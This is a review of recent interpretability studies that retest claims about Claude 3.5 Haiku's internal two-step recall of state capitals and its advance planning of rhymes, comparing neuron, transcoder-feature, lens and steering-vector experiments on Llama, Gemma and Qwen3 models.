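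Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of the same model 50 questions about state capitals. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons scored above their threshold. They picked 23 of these by hand, using automatically generated descriptions, and sorted them into six groups that match Haiku's, "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, which changed the top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, which has only two neurons, made Llama name the capitals of other states.

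The match between the six groups is less striking than it looks, because the team already knew Haiku's categories when they chose 23 neurons out of 257, and they had excluded 12 neurons from all their circuits by hand. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. The steering results are better evidence and suggest that the Texas neurons help select which capital the model names, although the team didn't swap in another state to see whether the model would name that state's capital.

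In an experiment covering all 50 questions, Arora and colleagues scaled a single neuron in layer 23, described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", between zero and twice its normal activation. They could flip the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions, which they take as evidence of a separate step from state to capital. Another explanation is possible, though, because the question mentions "the state containing Dallas", and a model that can no longer name a capital might simply fall back on the state.

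*ADAG* (2026), a later paper by the same team, automated the grouping of neurons. On the Dallas question, many of the automatic groups had labels about other states and their capitals, and steering them left the probability of "Austin" at around 96 per cent. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", at 93 per cent. Steering the single neuron had the same effect, and the same two explanations apply here.

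### Thousands of swaps

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) did 44,596 swap runs on Gemma-2-2B with the public cross-layer transcoder. The paper reports four kinds of question, and a fifth, about sounds, appears only in the released data.

Labelling a graph by hand for each of the 82 cities, characters, products and paintings would have taken weeks, so Birardi and Paulo wrote rules to do it. For each graph, they keep the features that together account for 95 per cent of the influence. A language model then writes four or five short "probe prompts" in the style of the original, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and the pipeline records where in each probe every feature is most active. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" gets the label "Texas". A feature in the later layers that peaks on a function word such as "is"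 just before "Austin" gets the label "Say (Austin)". Features that are active across most of a probe get a looser label, such as "(capital) related". The pipeline then groups features that have the same role and label.

The probes can correct a misreading based on a single prompt. On the Dallas prompt, one feature in layer 20 peaks on "is", as a detector for that word would. On the probes it also peaks on "the" and "as", each time shortly before "capital", so the rules label it "Say (capital)".

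But the labels also depend on which probes the pipeline uses. The Dallas and Oakland graphs share 29 features that have different labels in each. Fifteen change from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)", and four from "Texas" to "California". Birardi and Paulo count such changes as appropriate. Still, a feature that is active for both states can't by itself distinguish between them, so some features in the "Texas" group are probably about states in general.

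Each swap multiplied the original entity's features by −2 and amplified the target's features by 20. Attention patterns could respond to the change, which makes the test stricter than one with frozen attention. A swap counted as successful if the target answer appeared in the text that followed. The control used the same number of features from the same layers, drawn at random from outside the relevant groups.

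| Question | Swap pairs | Best variant | Random control | All groups, default strength | Middle step only, default strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 31.4% | 24.1% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 23.5% | 9.1% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

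The "best variant" column is generous because it shows the best result for each pair from seven combinations of groups, including a search for a strength that works where the default failed. The random sets had three attempts and the same search, so the comparison is fair, but 72.8 per cent is not the success rate of any fixed procedure.

The random figure for states is also doubtful. Elsewhere the paper gives 4.6 per cent for single random sets at default strength, and the best of three attempts can't be worse than the average attempt. Both figures are far below 72.8 per cent.

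For two-step recall, the last column matters most because the other columns include swaps of groups such as "Say (Sacramento)", which push the answer directly and would work whether or not the model used the state. Swapping only the state gave the new capital in about a quarter of cases. Swapping only the city succeeded in 8 per cent, and adding the city to the other two groups lowered the success rate from 44 per cent to about 31. Both city results fit a model that has already converted the city into a state. The book question gives stronger evidence that the middle step controls the answer, since replacing the book alone usually changed the author. For products and paintings there is little sign of such control, at least through these features.

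Birardi and Paulo also compared their automatic feature groups with groups labelled by a person. Only the Dallas graph had public human labels, so they used Texas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source. The automatic groups changed the answer to Austin for 40 states and the human groups for 38. The human groups used an average of four amplified features per swap, against 97 for the automatic groups. No swap worked when they shuffled the human labels. Amplifying the most influential features regardless of label worked for six states at most. An earlier, flawed version of that last control had reached a success rate of 82 per cent because its features had inherited the automatic labels.

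At default strength, interventions on the labelled groups removed the original answer in 93 per cent of the state swaps, but interventions on random features did so in 83 per cent. The loss of "Austin" after an intervention is therefore very weak evidence on its own. The two Texas neurons in Llama provide stronger evidence, because the model went on naming state capitals. Installing a new answer is much harder than removing the original one. Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska hardly ever worked as targets, perhaps because Gemma gives their capitals a low probability to begin with.

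Some swaps failed because the push was too strong, and the model produced fragments of programming code. Reducing the push from a factor of 20 to a factor of 5 fixed 37 of 42 failed swaps towards Oklahoma. Other failures can't be fixed this way. A swap from Vermont to Kansas yielded "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas but not its capital, and a swap from Windows to Oculus yielded "Rift", the name of the product, although the question asked for the founder. In these cases the features seem to represent something related to their labels but slightly different. Paintings pose further problems because first names such as "Claude" have many other uses and error nodes are more common in their graphs than in any others.

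### Editing the state without features

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested the Dallas claim on Gemma-3-4B-it using lenses instead of transcoders and attribution graphs. A lens decodes the residual stream at one token and layer into words. Researchers had used lenses in 2024 to argue that models answer two-step questions internally, but a model may not use a word that a lens decodes. Zahedi and colleagues therefore edited the words they found to test whether the model used them.

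Their main tool was the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026. It estimates how a small change at a given layer affects the final word scores, averaged over many texts, and so provides a direction for each word at each layer. To replace Texas with California, the team changed the residual stream $h$ at the Dallas token to

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat d_{T})\,\hat d_{T} + s\,|h \cdot \hat d_{T}|\,\hat d_{C}$$

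where $\hat d_T$ and $\hat d_C$ are the directions for the two states, each of length one. The edit removes the Texas component and adds $s$ times as much California, with $s = 4$. It leaves the rest of $h$ as it was and adds nothing for "Sacramento".

The model correctly answered 25 of the team's 46 questions about US cities and 30 of the 51 about cities elsewhere. In most of its errors, it gave the state or country instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa or "Switzerland" for Zurich. On the questions it got right, swapping the state at the city token gave the new capital in 92 per cent of 40 pairs, and swapping the country did so in 98 per cent. This was about as effective as copying the model's entire internal state from a prompt about the other city. Swapping the name of the city with the same method worked less often, in 65 and 85 per cent of cases, and random edits never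 worked. Of all the outside tests, this one comes closest to changing only the middle step.

It also shows that a readable word can be misleading. "Texas" also appears at the final token, from layer 23. Swapping the state at that token gave the new capital in at most 8 per cent of US pairs, and on the Dallas question the model answered "California". The model had evidently computed the capital from the copy of the state at the city token.

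The results for cities outside the US are harder to interpret. For US questions, the state almost always became readable at the final token in an earlier layer than the capital, as one would expect from two steps. For the others, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77 per cent of cases, as one would expect from a memorised link. Yet swapping the country still changed the answer nearly every time. Perhaps the order in which words become readable is a poor guide to the order of computation. Or the model may have both a two-step route and a memorised one, as Haiku's graph suggested, and an edit at four times the original strength overrides the memorised one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

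### Different methods, similar questions

The neuron results and the *MicroLens* swaps both counter the objection that the Texas step is a product of transcoder training, and the swaps are the cleaner intervention. Cross-layer transcoders are also more likely to omit a real middle step than to show a false one.

These results agree, but they come from different models: the neurons from Llama, the features from Haiku and Gemma 2, and the lens directions from Gemma 3. They support the claim that several models use a representation of the state, but they don't confirm one model's circuit twice. The neuron and feature methods also share an assumption, because both freeze attention when they assign credit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to fill this gap by tracing the signals that direct attention. On the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B,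 information about "state" moves to "containing", which then connects to "Dallas".

The examples vary much less than the methods, since nearly all are questions about the capital of the place that contains some city, often in the same words. The largest sets include every US state, which makes it unlikely that Dallas was a lucky choice, but they still test only one kind of question, in one sentence template. When Birardi and Paulo tried other subjects, the success rate for swapping only the middle step ranged from 63 per cent for books to 1 per cent for paintings. Some of that range must come from poor features, so the low figures don't prove that Gemma memorised the answers.

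For US capitals, there is good evidence that models from three developers retrieve the state and use it. Testing the Haiku paper's broader statement, that the model "routinely" reasons in several internal steps, would require similar swaps on questions with other structures and with more than one intermediate fact. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma 100 deduction and state-tracking questions that take several steps in a row. For 63 per cent of the questions Gemma went on to answer correctly, the right answer was the Jacobian lens's top word before Gemma wrote any reasoning. But the team made no edits in this experiment, so it doesn't show which internal steps, if any, produced those answers.

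## Planning a rhyme, retested with feature graphs

The state-capital experiments concern a single word and the step that leads to it. The claim about poems is bolder because it concerns a word the model won't write until several words later. A model could improvise, writing the line as it comes and choosing a word that fits both rhyme and sense only at the end, or it could pick the rhyme first and write the line towards it. Anthropic says its researchers expected improvisation and set out to demonstrate it.

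### The carrot couplet

Asked to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "rabbit" back through an attribution graph and found that much of the path ran through the line break, which is a separate token. Features active on "it", at the end of the first line, contributed to features for the sounds "eet", "it" and "et". These contributed to features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, which then contributed to "say rabbit" features just before the last word. Haiku therefore had two candidate rhymes active before it wrote any of the second line.

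The team then suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, and Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, the line ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme. They also suppressed both candidates and added "green" at each token in turn, which had an effect only at the line break. The location matters because a change just before the last word can alter that word even in a model that doesn't plan, while a change at the line break has to influence a choice several words away.

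The team used a second graph, for the word "like", to examine the wording before the rhyme. The "rabbit" features at the line break fed into features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the team suppressed "rabbit", Haiku replaced this transition with one that suited "habit". The team also had Haiku rewrite the whole line 500 times under each intervention, and both the structure and the ending of the line changed.

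The evidence from other poems is weaker. The team injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. Some of the new lines lead up to the word well, such as "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", which followed a first line about moonlight. In others nothing leads up to it, as when a poem about a bot named Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green". One line listed among the successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the team may also have counted related words. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that either the transcoder missed the others or Haiku doesn't always plan.

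### What counts as planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen divide the claim into two conditions. A model that has read $n$ tokens does forward planning if it has an internal representation of a word that causes it to write that word at position $n+k$, where $k>1$. It does backward planning if the same representation also causes it to choose words in between that lead up to the planned one.

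The smallest example of planning spans two words. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. If a representation of "accountant" is already active at "is" and causes both words, the model has planned forward and backward. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, had given a similar example, "An astronomer", in an online comment on the Haiku work and called it "very, very small scale planning".

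Forward planning alone is an easier condition to meet. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" and later write "Austin" because of that representation. But it would write "is" first for any capital, so the plan does not affect the choice of "is".

Predicting a later word from a model's internal states is even weaker evidence of planning. A model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is predictable far ahead without planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave several models the opening sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. For some models, a probe trained on the prompt's last token could predict the animal fairly well. The pair then replaced every internal state at that token with the states from a prompt that had produced a different animal. The models switched to that animal in fewer than one case in ten, so whatever the probe detected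 had little influence on the choice.

### The same carrot in Gemma

Five months after the Haiku paper, Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the prompt used with Haiku to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B (*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, 2025). Gemma's second line was "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

The team took its features from sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of Gemma's MLPs, and required a planning feature to meet two criteria. The first, future-token encoding, concerns what the feature writes. Its output direction, converted into word scores, must have the later word among its top few. The second, precursor influence, is a test by intervention. The team subtracts the direction $W_\ell[f]$ of feature $f$ from the residual stream $h$ at an earlier token,

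$$h' = h - \alpha\, W_\ell[f]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and lets the model continue from there. The next token has to change, at least one token between it and the later word has to change, and the later word has to disappear from the text. If a feature meets the first criterion but matters only just before its word appears, the team calls that improvisation.

These criteria don't quite match Hanna and Ameisen's definitions. Precursor influence requires the words in between to change, but doesn't require them to have been leading up to the later word. It is stricter in another way, since "an accountant" could never qualify because there is no token between the two words.

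Testing every feature at every layer and token would take millions of runs, so for each word Gemma wrote, the team looked for a circuit, a small set of features that recovered at least 60 per cent of the original prediction with all others set to zero. They then tested the circuit's features in clusters that promote the same later word.

No circuit for the words before the rhyme met both criteria. The team also inspected the circuit for "habit" itself, which has about 26,000 features, counting each feature once for every token where it is active. One group responds to sounds such as "t" and "et", and another to compulsion, as in "must" or "had to grab". Features that produce "habit" affected the output only at the last step, and suppressing them left the earlier words unchanged. Nainani and colleagues propose, as a working hypothesis, that sound and meaning combine late to select the word.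 This is the improvisation Anthropic had expected to find in Haiku. Gemma's line fits that reading, since "a crunchy" suggests a snack more than a habit.

The analysis could have missed a plan. The circuit may leave up to 40 per cent of the prediction unexplained, and 26,000 features are too many to read closely. The autoencoders also came from the base model, not the instruction-tuned one. Because the poetry result rests on a single prompt, it is weak evidence about how Gemma rhymes in general, though it is good evidence that Gemma didn't write this couplet the way Haiku did.

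### Planning in Gemma's code

The same team ran its method on 60 short Python exercises from the MBPP dataset, all of which the instruction-tuned Gemma could solve. The method found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the other 36 received neither label. Some cases were ambiguous because the later word was already in the prompt, or because suppressing the features made the output nonsensical.

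One exercise asks for a list of pairs sorted by their second element, which Python numbers 1, so Gemma's solution contains "x[1]". Just before Gemma wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, features on the preceding "sorted" already pointed to "1". With those features suppressed, Gemma closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, left out the rule and failed the exercise.

Another of the team's examples suggests that the criteria are too lenient. The exercise asks for the $n$-th tetrahedral number, $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, and the planned token is the "2" in the last factor. When the team suppressed features that write "2", Gemma tried a recursive solution, which failed. The earliest of these features is active on "find", in the opening instruction to write a function. Gemma can attend only to earlier tokens, and the description of what to find comes after "find". That feature therefore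 can't have been a plan for this formula, though it passed both tests. This makes the code results weaker evidence of planning than they appear. The carrot result is, if anything, slightly stronger, because the team found no plan there even with a lenient test.

Nainani and colleagues also gave the 24 labelled exercises to the base model, which had no instruction tuning. It solved all 11 of the improvisation exercises but only seven of the 13 planning ones. The instruction-tuned model's perfect score is uninformative because the team had discarded every exercise it failed. On the tetrahedral exercise, the base model had features pointing to "2" and others pointing to a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. On an exercise about arranging digits into the largest possible number, it worked toward "max" and never sorted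 the digits.

The team concludes that instruction tuning refines a planning ability the base model already has. That may be right, but the planning exercises could be harder, and 13 is a small number.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using attribution graphs built from per-layer transcoders. They started with tasks in which the model has to plan only one word past the next one. Each prompt strongly suggests a particular word, and the model must first write a short word that agrees with it.

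| Task | Example prompt | Expected answer | Prompts | Success on the rarer form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | 458 | "an": above 80% only from 14B |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | 360 | "is": perfect from 8B |
| el / la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es (the sea animal with eight tentacles is) | el pulpo | 411 | "la": never above 60% |

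The smallest models nearly always chose the more common form in the two English tasks. On the dog problems, they subtracted correctly but used the wrong verb, writing phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

In the 14B model's graph for the accountant prompt, features for accounting are active on "is". They feed features that promote the word "accountant", which in turn feed features that promote "an". To test this across the whole set, the pair used a rule to find planning features automatically. A feature qualified if it was active at the end of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most.

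They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. On prompts that call for "an", zeroing lowered the probability of the right article and multiplying raised it sharply, even in the 4B and 8B models, which often fail. On prompts that call for "a", neither had much effect, presumably because the models favour "a" anyway. Multiplying randomly chosen active features didn't improve performance.

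These results could also arise if the direction that an "accountant" feature writes happened to raise the score of "an" by itself. To check, the pair repeated the interventions with the model's other features frozen, so that only this direct effect could reach the output. The effects were much weaker, and multiplying the features now hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through later features, such as those for saying "an".

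Hanna and Ameisen respond to the objection that "an accountant" is a stock phrase that the model treats as one long word. They answer that the interventions also worked on the verb task, and "is 1 dog left" is not a stock phrase. In Spanish, they found few planning features and the interventions had little effect. They also tried ten sentences in Chinese, where nouns take different measure words, much as English has a "loaf" of bread. Swapping planning features between sentences produced the expected measure word in about 20 per cent of cases with the weakest model and 52 per cent with the strongest.

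The 4B and 8B models seem to have the mechanism but not to use it reliably. Far fewer planning features were active when they failed on "an" than when they succeeded. Instruction tuning had no consistent effect, since the base models were slightly better at "an" and the tuned models were much better at "is". This doesn't fit well with the idea that tuning improves planning in general.

### How Qwen3 finds a rhyme

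For couplets, the pair had Qwen3-32B write 985 opening lines on 43 topics, so that the smaller models would not be completing memorised poems. They used a pronouncing dictionary to check for rhymes. The 14B model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if matching vowels also counted. Given "Two hearts entwined where vows take root," it wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit."

Hanna and Ameisen then traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model. The larger models share a mechanism, but it differs from Haiku's. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed," the 14B model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". At the end of the first line, it has features for the sound "-ayed", whereas Haiku had features for whole words. The rhyme has little effect on how the second line begins. About halfway through, features that signal that the line is nearing its end become active and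 direct attention back to the end of the first line. Rhyme features then become active in the second line and eventually produce "laid".

Interventions support this account. On couplets that the models had previously rhymed every time, suppressing the features for an approaching line end cut rhyming to below 20 per cent in all but the smallest model. Boosting the same features early in the line made models rhyme more than two words too soon, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

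To test forward planning, the pair multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added the rhyme features of a randomly chosen couplet with a different sound, at seven times their original strength. The 14B model then ended its line on the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, or up to 60 per cent counting vowel matches. They compared the 40 per cent with the model's ordinary success rate of 60 per cent. That comparison makes the intervention look more effective than it was, because they intervened only on couplets that the model had rhymed correctly without help. Still, the features clearly have some control over a word that comes much later.

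The steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged from the originals sooner than randomly resampled lines did. Nainani's criteria require little more than this. But a line can change without leading up to its last word any better, so the pair devised another test.

### Whether the new wording leads to the new rhyme

The test is whether a line written under steering makes the new rhyme easier to reach. For the couplet about fury, for example, the new rhyme might be the sound of "night". The steered line below is invented for illustration.

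1. Without steering, the model writes "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".
2. With steering towards "-ight", it writes, say, "Hope flickers softly in the night".
3. The researchers cut the last word from both lines, which leaves "Hope flickers where the shadows" and "Hope flickers softly in the".
4. They give the model each fragment, steer it towards "-ight" both times, and check whether the word it adds rhymes with "night".

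If the steered model was preparing for its rhyme, the second fragment should do better. "In the" leads easily to "night" or "light", while "where the shadows" needs a verb. Because the steering is the same for both fragments, any difference must come from their wording.

Hanna and Ameisen found that the model reached the new rhyme about as often from its original wording as from the wording it had written under steering. Steering had changed the words, but the changes did little to make the new rhyme more likely.

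They also gave the model both fragments without steering and counted how often it returned to the original rhyme. It did so nearly 100 per cent of the time after the original wording and nearly 60 per cent after the steered wording. The drop is weak evidence that the steered wording had moved away from the old rhyme, because the figure near 100 was almost guaranteed. They had kept only couplets that rhymed, and a model given its own line without the last word will tend to supply the same word again. Sixty per cent is also high for wording supposedly built around a new rhyme.

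This is the main evidence for their conclusion that Qwen3 plans couplets forward but hardly backward. Its weakness is that the steering adds a sound shared by many words, so the model can often end a line on one of them without much preparation. A plan for one particular word, such as "rabbit", would constrain the wording more and would be easier to detect. The results for the 8B and 14B models do lean slightly towards backward planning.

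In a small minority of couplets, the 14B model has features for a specific word ahead of time. For example, a feature for saying "night" is active before the model writes "in the night". The pair amplified such features while the models continued fragments of children's stories, which didn't need to rhyme. Amplifying "night" changed "saw a cat and started to follow it" to "saw a cat in the night", and amplifying "dream" produced phrases such as "recurring dream". Only about 10 per cent of the 14B model's outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and had wording adapted to fit it.

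Nobody has run the fragment test on Haiku. The evidence for backward planning in Haiku is the graph for "like", the intervention based on it and the rewritten lines. The line about the path of "a lone white rabbit" would probably pass the test, but the one about the bot that tried to be "helpful and green" probably wouldn't. Some of the gap between the models may therefore come from the fragment test being a stricter standard of proof.

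### Repeating the intervention at every token

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) revisited the experiment that had placed Haiku's plan for a rhyme at the line break. The new study covered four base models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six public cross-layer transcoders, in seven combinations. Each prompt was a four-line poem missing only its last word. At each token in turn, Jacopin suppressed features for the expected rhyme and added a feature for a word with a different ending.

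In six combinations the intervention worked only at the final token, directly before the missing word, and in the seventh only at the token before that. Intervening at the line breaks had no effect. Even at the best position, the added word became likely enough to change the text in just two combinations, with a probability of 48 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 85 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. One would expect these results from models that improvise.

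Jacopin also intervened at the line break and had models write the whole last line, as Haiku had done. In 703 of 720 samples, the added word came out as the first word of the line and the rhyme didn't change, as if the features were an instruction to say the word immediately.

That result may reflect the features as much as the models. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for these transcoders and selected features by the words they promote, which favours features for saying a word immediately over features that represent a word to be used later. A survey of every feature active at the line break found no surplus of rhyme features, but it also judged features by what they promote. Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition, not a refutation. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), an earlier paper by the same author, had reported replicating Haiku's planning site in Gemma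 and Llama. A note added in July 2026 corrects this, as the effective site had been the final token, not the line break.

### Why the open models might differ from Haiku

Hanna and Ameisen favour model size as the explanation. Success on "an" rises steadily from 4B to 14B, and control over the rhyme appears in the 8B and 14B models. Anthropic hasn't published the size of Haiku, but it is presumably much larger than Gemma-2-2B. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that planning is hard to learn and that ordinary training gives little reason to learn it. During training, the text supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have got it wrong, so the model never has to continue a sentence it prepared badly. Size can't be the full explanation if *What's the plan?* (2026), which steers models without transcoders, is right that both kinds of planning occur in open models from one billion parameters upwards.

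Imperfect feature detection could produce the same negative results. The rule for finding rhyme features in Qwen3 looked for features that respond to short tokens with a shared vowel or final consonant. The pair report that most of the features it found were right, but that it missed a good deal. Detection is harder in Qwen3 because the model represents a sound like "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the consonant. Any features that the rule missed would have kept promoting the old rhyme while the others promoted the new one. The resulting line might suit neither rhyme, and the fragment test would then show no difference even in a model that normally plans backward.

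Missed features explain "Beneath the gray lay stray" less well. If the model had already selected one closing word, boosting the features for an approaching line end should have made that word appear earlier. Instead, the model produced a string of rhymes, as if it had only the sound to work from.

The choice of steering strength adds another uncertainty. The pair chose −3 and 7 by manual search, and the settings that produce the new rhyme most often may not be the best for revealing changes in wording. Their results with features for specific words also depended on the strength. Jacopin found the best strength ranged from 1 to 25 across combinations. In one combination, swapping a single added feature raised the increase in the word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. Jacopin also notes that the Haiku paper doesn't report its steering strength.

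Haiku's 70 per cent and Qwen3's 40 per cent don't measure how much better Haiku plans, because the relative strength of the interventions is unknown and the figures count different things. Haiku's figure counts one particular word, while Qwen3's counts any full rhyme with a new sound. The "a" and "an" results depend less on such choices, since the pair used the same two settings, zero and five, for every model. A fragment test on the larger Gemma 3 models, which already have public transcoders, would make it easier to separate size from the other explanations.

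## Planning a rhyme, retested without transcoders

When Nainani and colleagues or Jacopin found no plan in a model, the trained features they used may have missed it. A test that works directly on the model's internal states can't have this problem, because it doesn't use a trained substitute for any part of the model.

A test without transcoders is cruder in some ways. The state at one token contains everything the model has computed there, including topic, grammar and sound. If researchers copy or shift the whole state, they learn that something in it matters but not which part, so they have to choose prompts that differ in little except the rhyme. They also don't get a diagram of the model's intermediate steps.

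### Steering with an average difference

In *What's the plan?* (2026), Jim Maar and Denis Paperno, with Callum McDougall and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 series. They sorted words into rhyme families, such as "king" and "ring" or "night" and "light". For each of ten families, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 opening lines, of which the team used 85 to build the intervention and 20 to test it.

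To move a couplet from family A to family B, they add this vector to the residual stream:

$$s_{A \to B} = m\,(\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A), \qquad m = 1.5$$

Here $\bar{x}_A$ is the model's average state, at one layer and one token, over the 85 lines that end in family A. The lines differ in topic and wording, so averaging removes most of those differences and leaves what the lines share, mainly the rhyme. If one number in the state averages 2 for lines ending in "-ick" and 4 for lines ending in "-ain", the team adds 3 to it. They make this change at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and then let the model write the second line.

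For example, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering on the last word worked in every model. Most models ended the second line in the target rhyme family about as often as they rhymed correctly without steering. The base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest rhymers, fell well short of that. Larger models rhymed more reliably, and instruction tuning helped. The model family also mattered, since the tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymed slightly better than the tuned Qwen3 8B. All the steered rates are somewhat inflated because the team used the layer and position that worked best for each model and pair of rhyme families.

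Jacopin reran the steering on three of the 23 models and objected to the fixed multiplier. The average difference had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying both by 1.5 produces steering vectors of very different lengths. This is a fair objection to ranking the models by their steered rates, although a longer vector doesn't necessarily have a stronger effect, since the states it is added to may be longer too. The rerun is not a close check on the original rates because it steered four-fifths of the way through each model, whereas steering on the last word usually works best in lower layers.

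### What steering the rhyme word leaves open

Maar and colleagues count successful steering as evidence of forward planning. For steering on the last word of the first line, that requires a loose definition of planning, because a model that improvises its rhymes also uses that word. At the end of the second line, it can attend back to "wing", retrieve the sound and produce "sing". If the intervention has made the state at "wing" resemble that of an "-ight" word, the same model will retrieve "-ight" and produce "light". The intervention has in effect changed the prompt, so it should work on any model that can rhyme, whether or not the model selects a rhyming word in advance.

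Steering at the line break is more informative because a line break has no sound. If the state there controls the rhyme, the model must have moved the rhyme information to that token. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both their base and tuned versions. The effect was slightly weaker than at the last word, perhaps because information about the original rhyme could still reach later tokens from the unsteered word.

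An experiment on Gemma 3 27B supports this explanation. The team blocked attention to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model rhymed poorly only when they blocked both, so either position can apparently supply the rhyme.

The team also looked at sparse-autoencoder features, although none of the main results depend on them. In Gemma 2 9B, one feature for "-ight" words is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when no rhyme is due. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar feature is not active at the line break, and steering at that position doesn't work.

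### Whether the wording leads to the rhyme

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues asked whether the second line favours its rhyme even when the model can't see the first line:

1. The model completes "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
2. The researchers delete the first line and the last word, which leaves "And stood for years, enduring every".
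3. The model supplies a last word, without any steering.
4. The researchers count how often that word belongs to the "-ick" family.

Some words will rhyme by chance, so the team estimated the chance rate from how often the new word belonged to one of the other rhyme families. All 23 models exceeded that rate. The team then applied the test to lines written under steering. These lines led to a word in the target family about as often as ordinary lines led to a word in their own, so steering had changed the wording in a way that suited the new ending.

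This is the main evidence for the team's conclusion that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models with one billion parameters or more but weaker in small ones. It is better evidence than the steering rates because, if a model were improvising, changing the sound it reads at the end of a line shouldn't by itself make the words before the next rhyme lead up to that sound.

Topic could still explain part of the result. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, and so is the line after it, which makes "light" a likely last word even without a plan to rhyme. The steered lines partly rule this out, because the first line stays the same while the target changes. But the average difference may also carry some meaning shared by "night", "light" and "bright". The team rewrote sets in which too many lines ended in the same word, which should have reduced this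 effect.

The other explanation is that the model may improvise, writing until it reaches a point where a rhyming word fits. Deleting that word would then leave a fragment that suits the rhyme only because of where the model ended the line. The team's chance level doesn't correct for this.

They also measured how soon steering affects the second line by comparing the steered and unsteered predictions at every token. In one couplet by Gemma 3 27B, steering towards "-ight" changed the most likely second word from "it" to "all". Larger and instruction-tuned models generally showed more such changes, but where the first change occurred depended much less on size. As with the steered lines in Qwen3, a change in wording doesn't show that the new words help the model reach its rhyme.

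### A sound or a particular word

The claim about Haiku was that it represented particular words, "rabbit" and "habit", before it began the line. Steering between rhyme families can't test this, because a model could represent only the rhyme sound in advance and select the word later.

Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light", which rhyme, so a change from one to the other can't be due to sound. They built a steering vector from a handful of first lines that strongly suggested one of the words. They applied it at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight" and sampled 500 second lines. Steering changed the share of lines ending in the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suspect that planning for specific words emerges as models get larger. That is plausible, but the documented test used only one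 opening line, and the vector could have carried a theme of darkness or brightness instead of a choice of word.

The team also tested planned words outside poetry. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and wrote questions that called for each. When they steered a question about eyes towards "heart", all 23 models wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before reaching the noun. Hanna and Ameisen had found that Qwen3 reliably chose "an" only at 14 billion parameters, but the results are compatible, since steering can reveal a mechanism that a model doesn't use reliably by itself.

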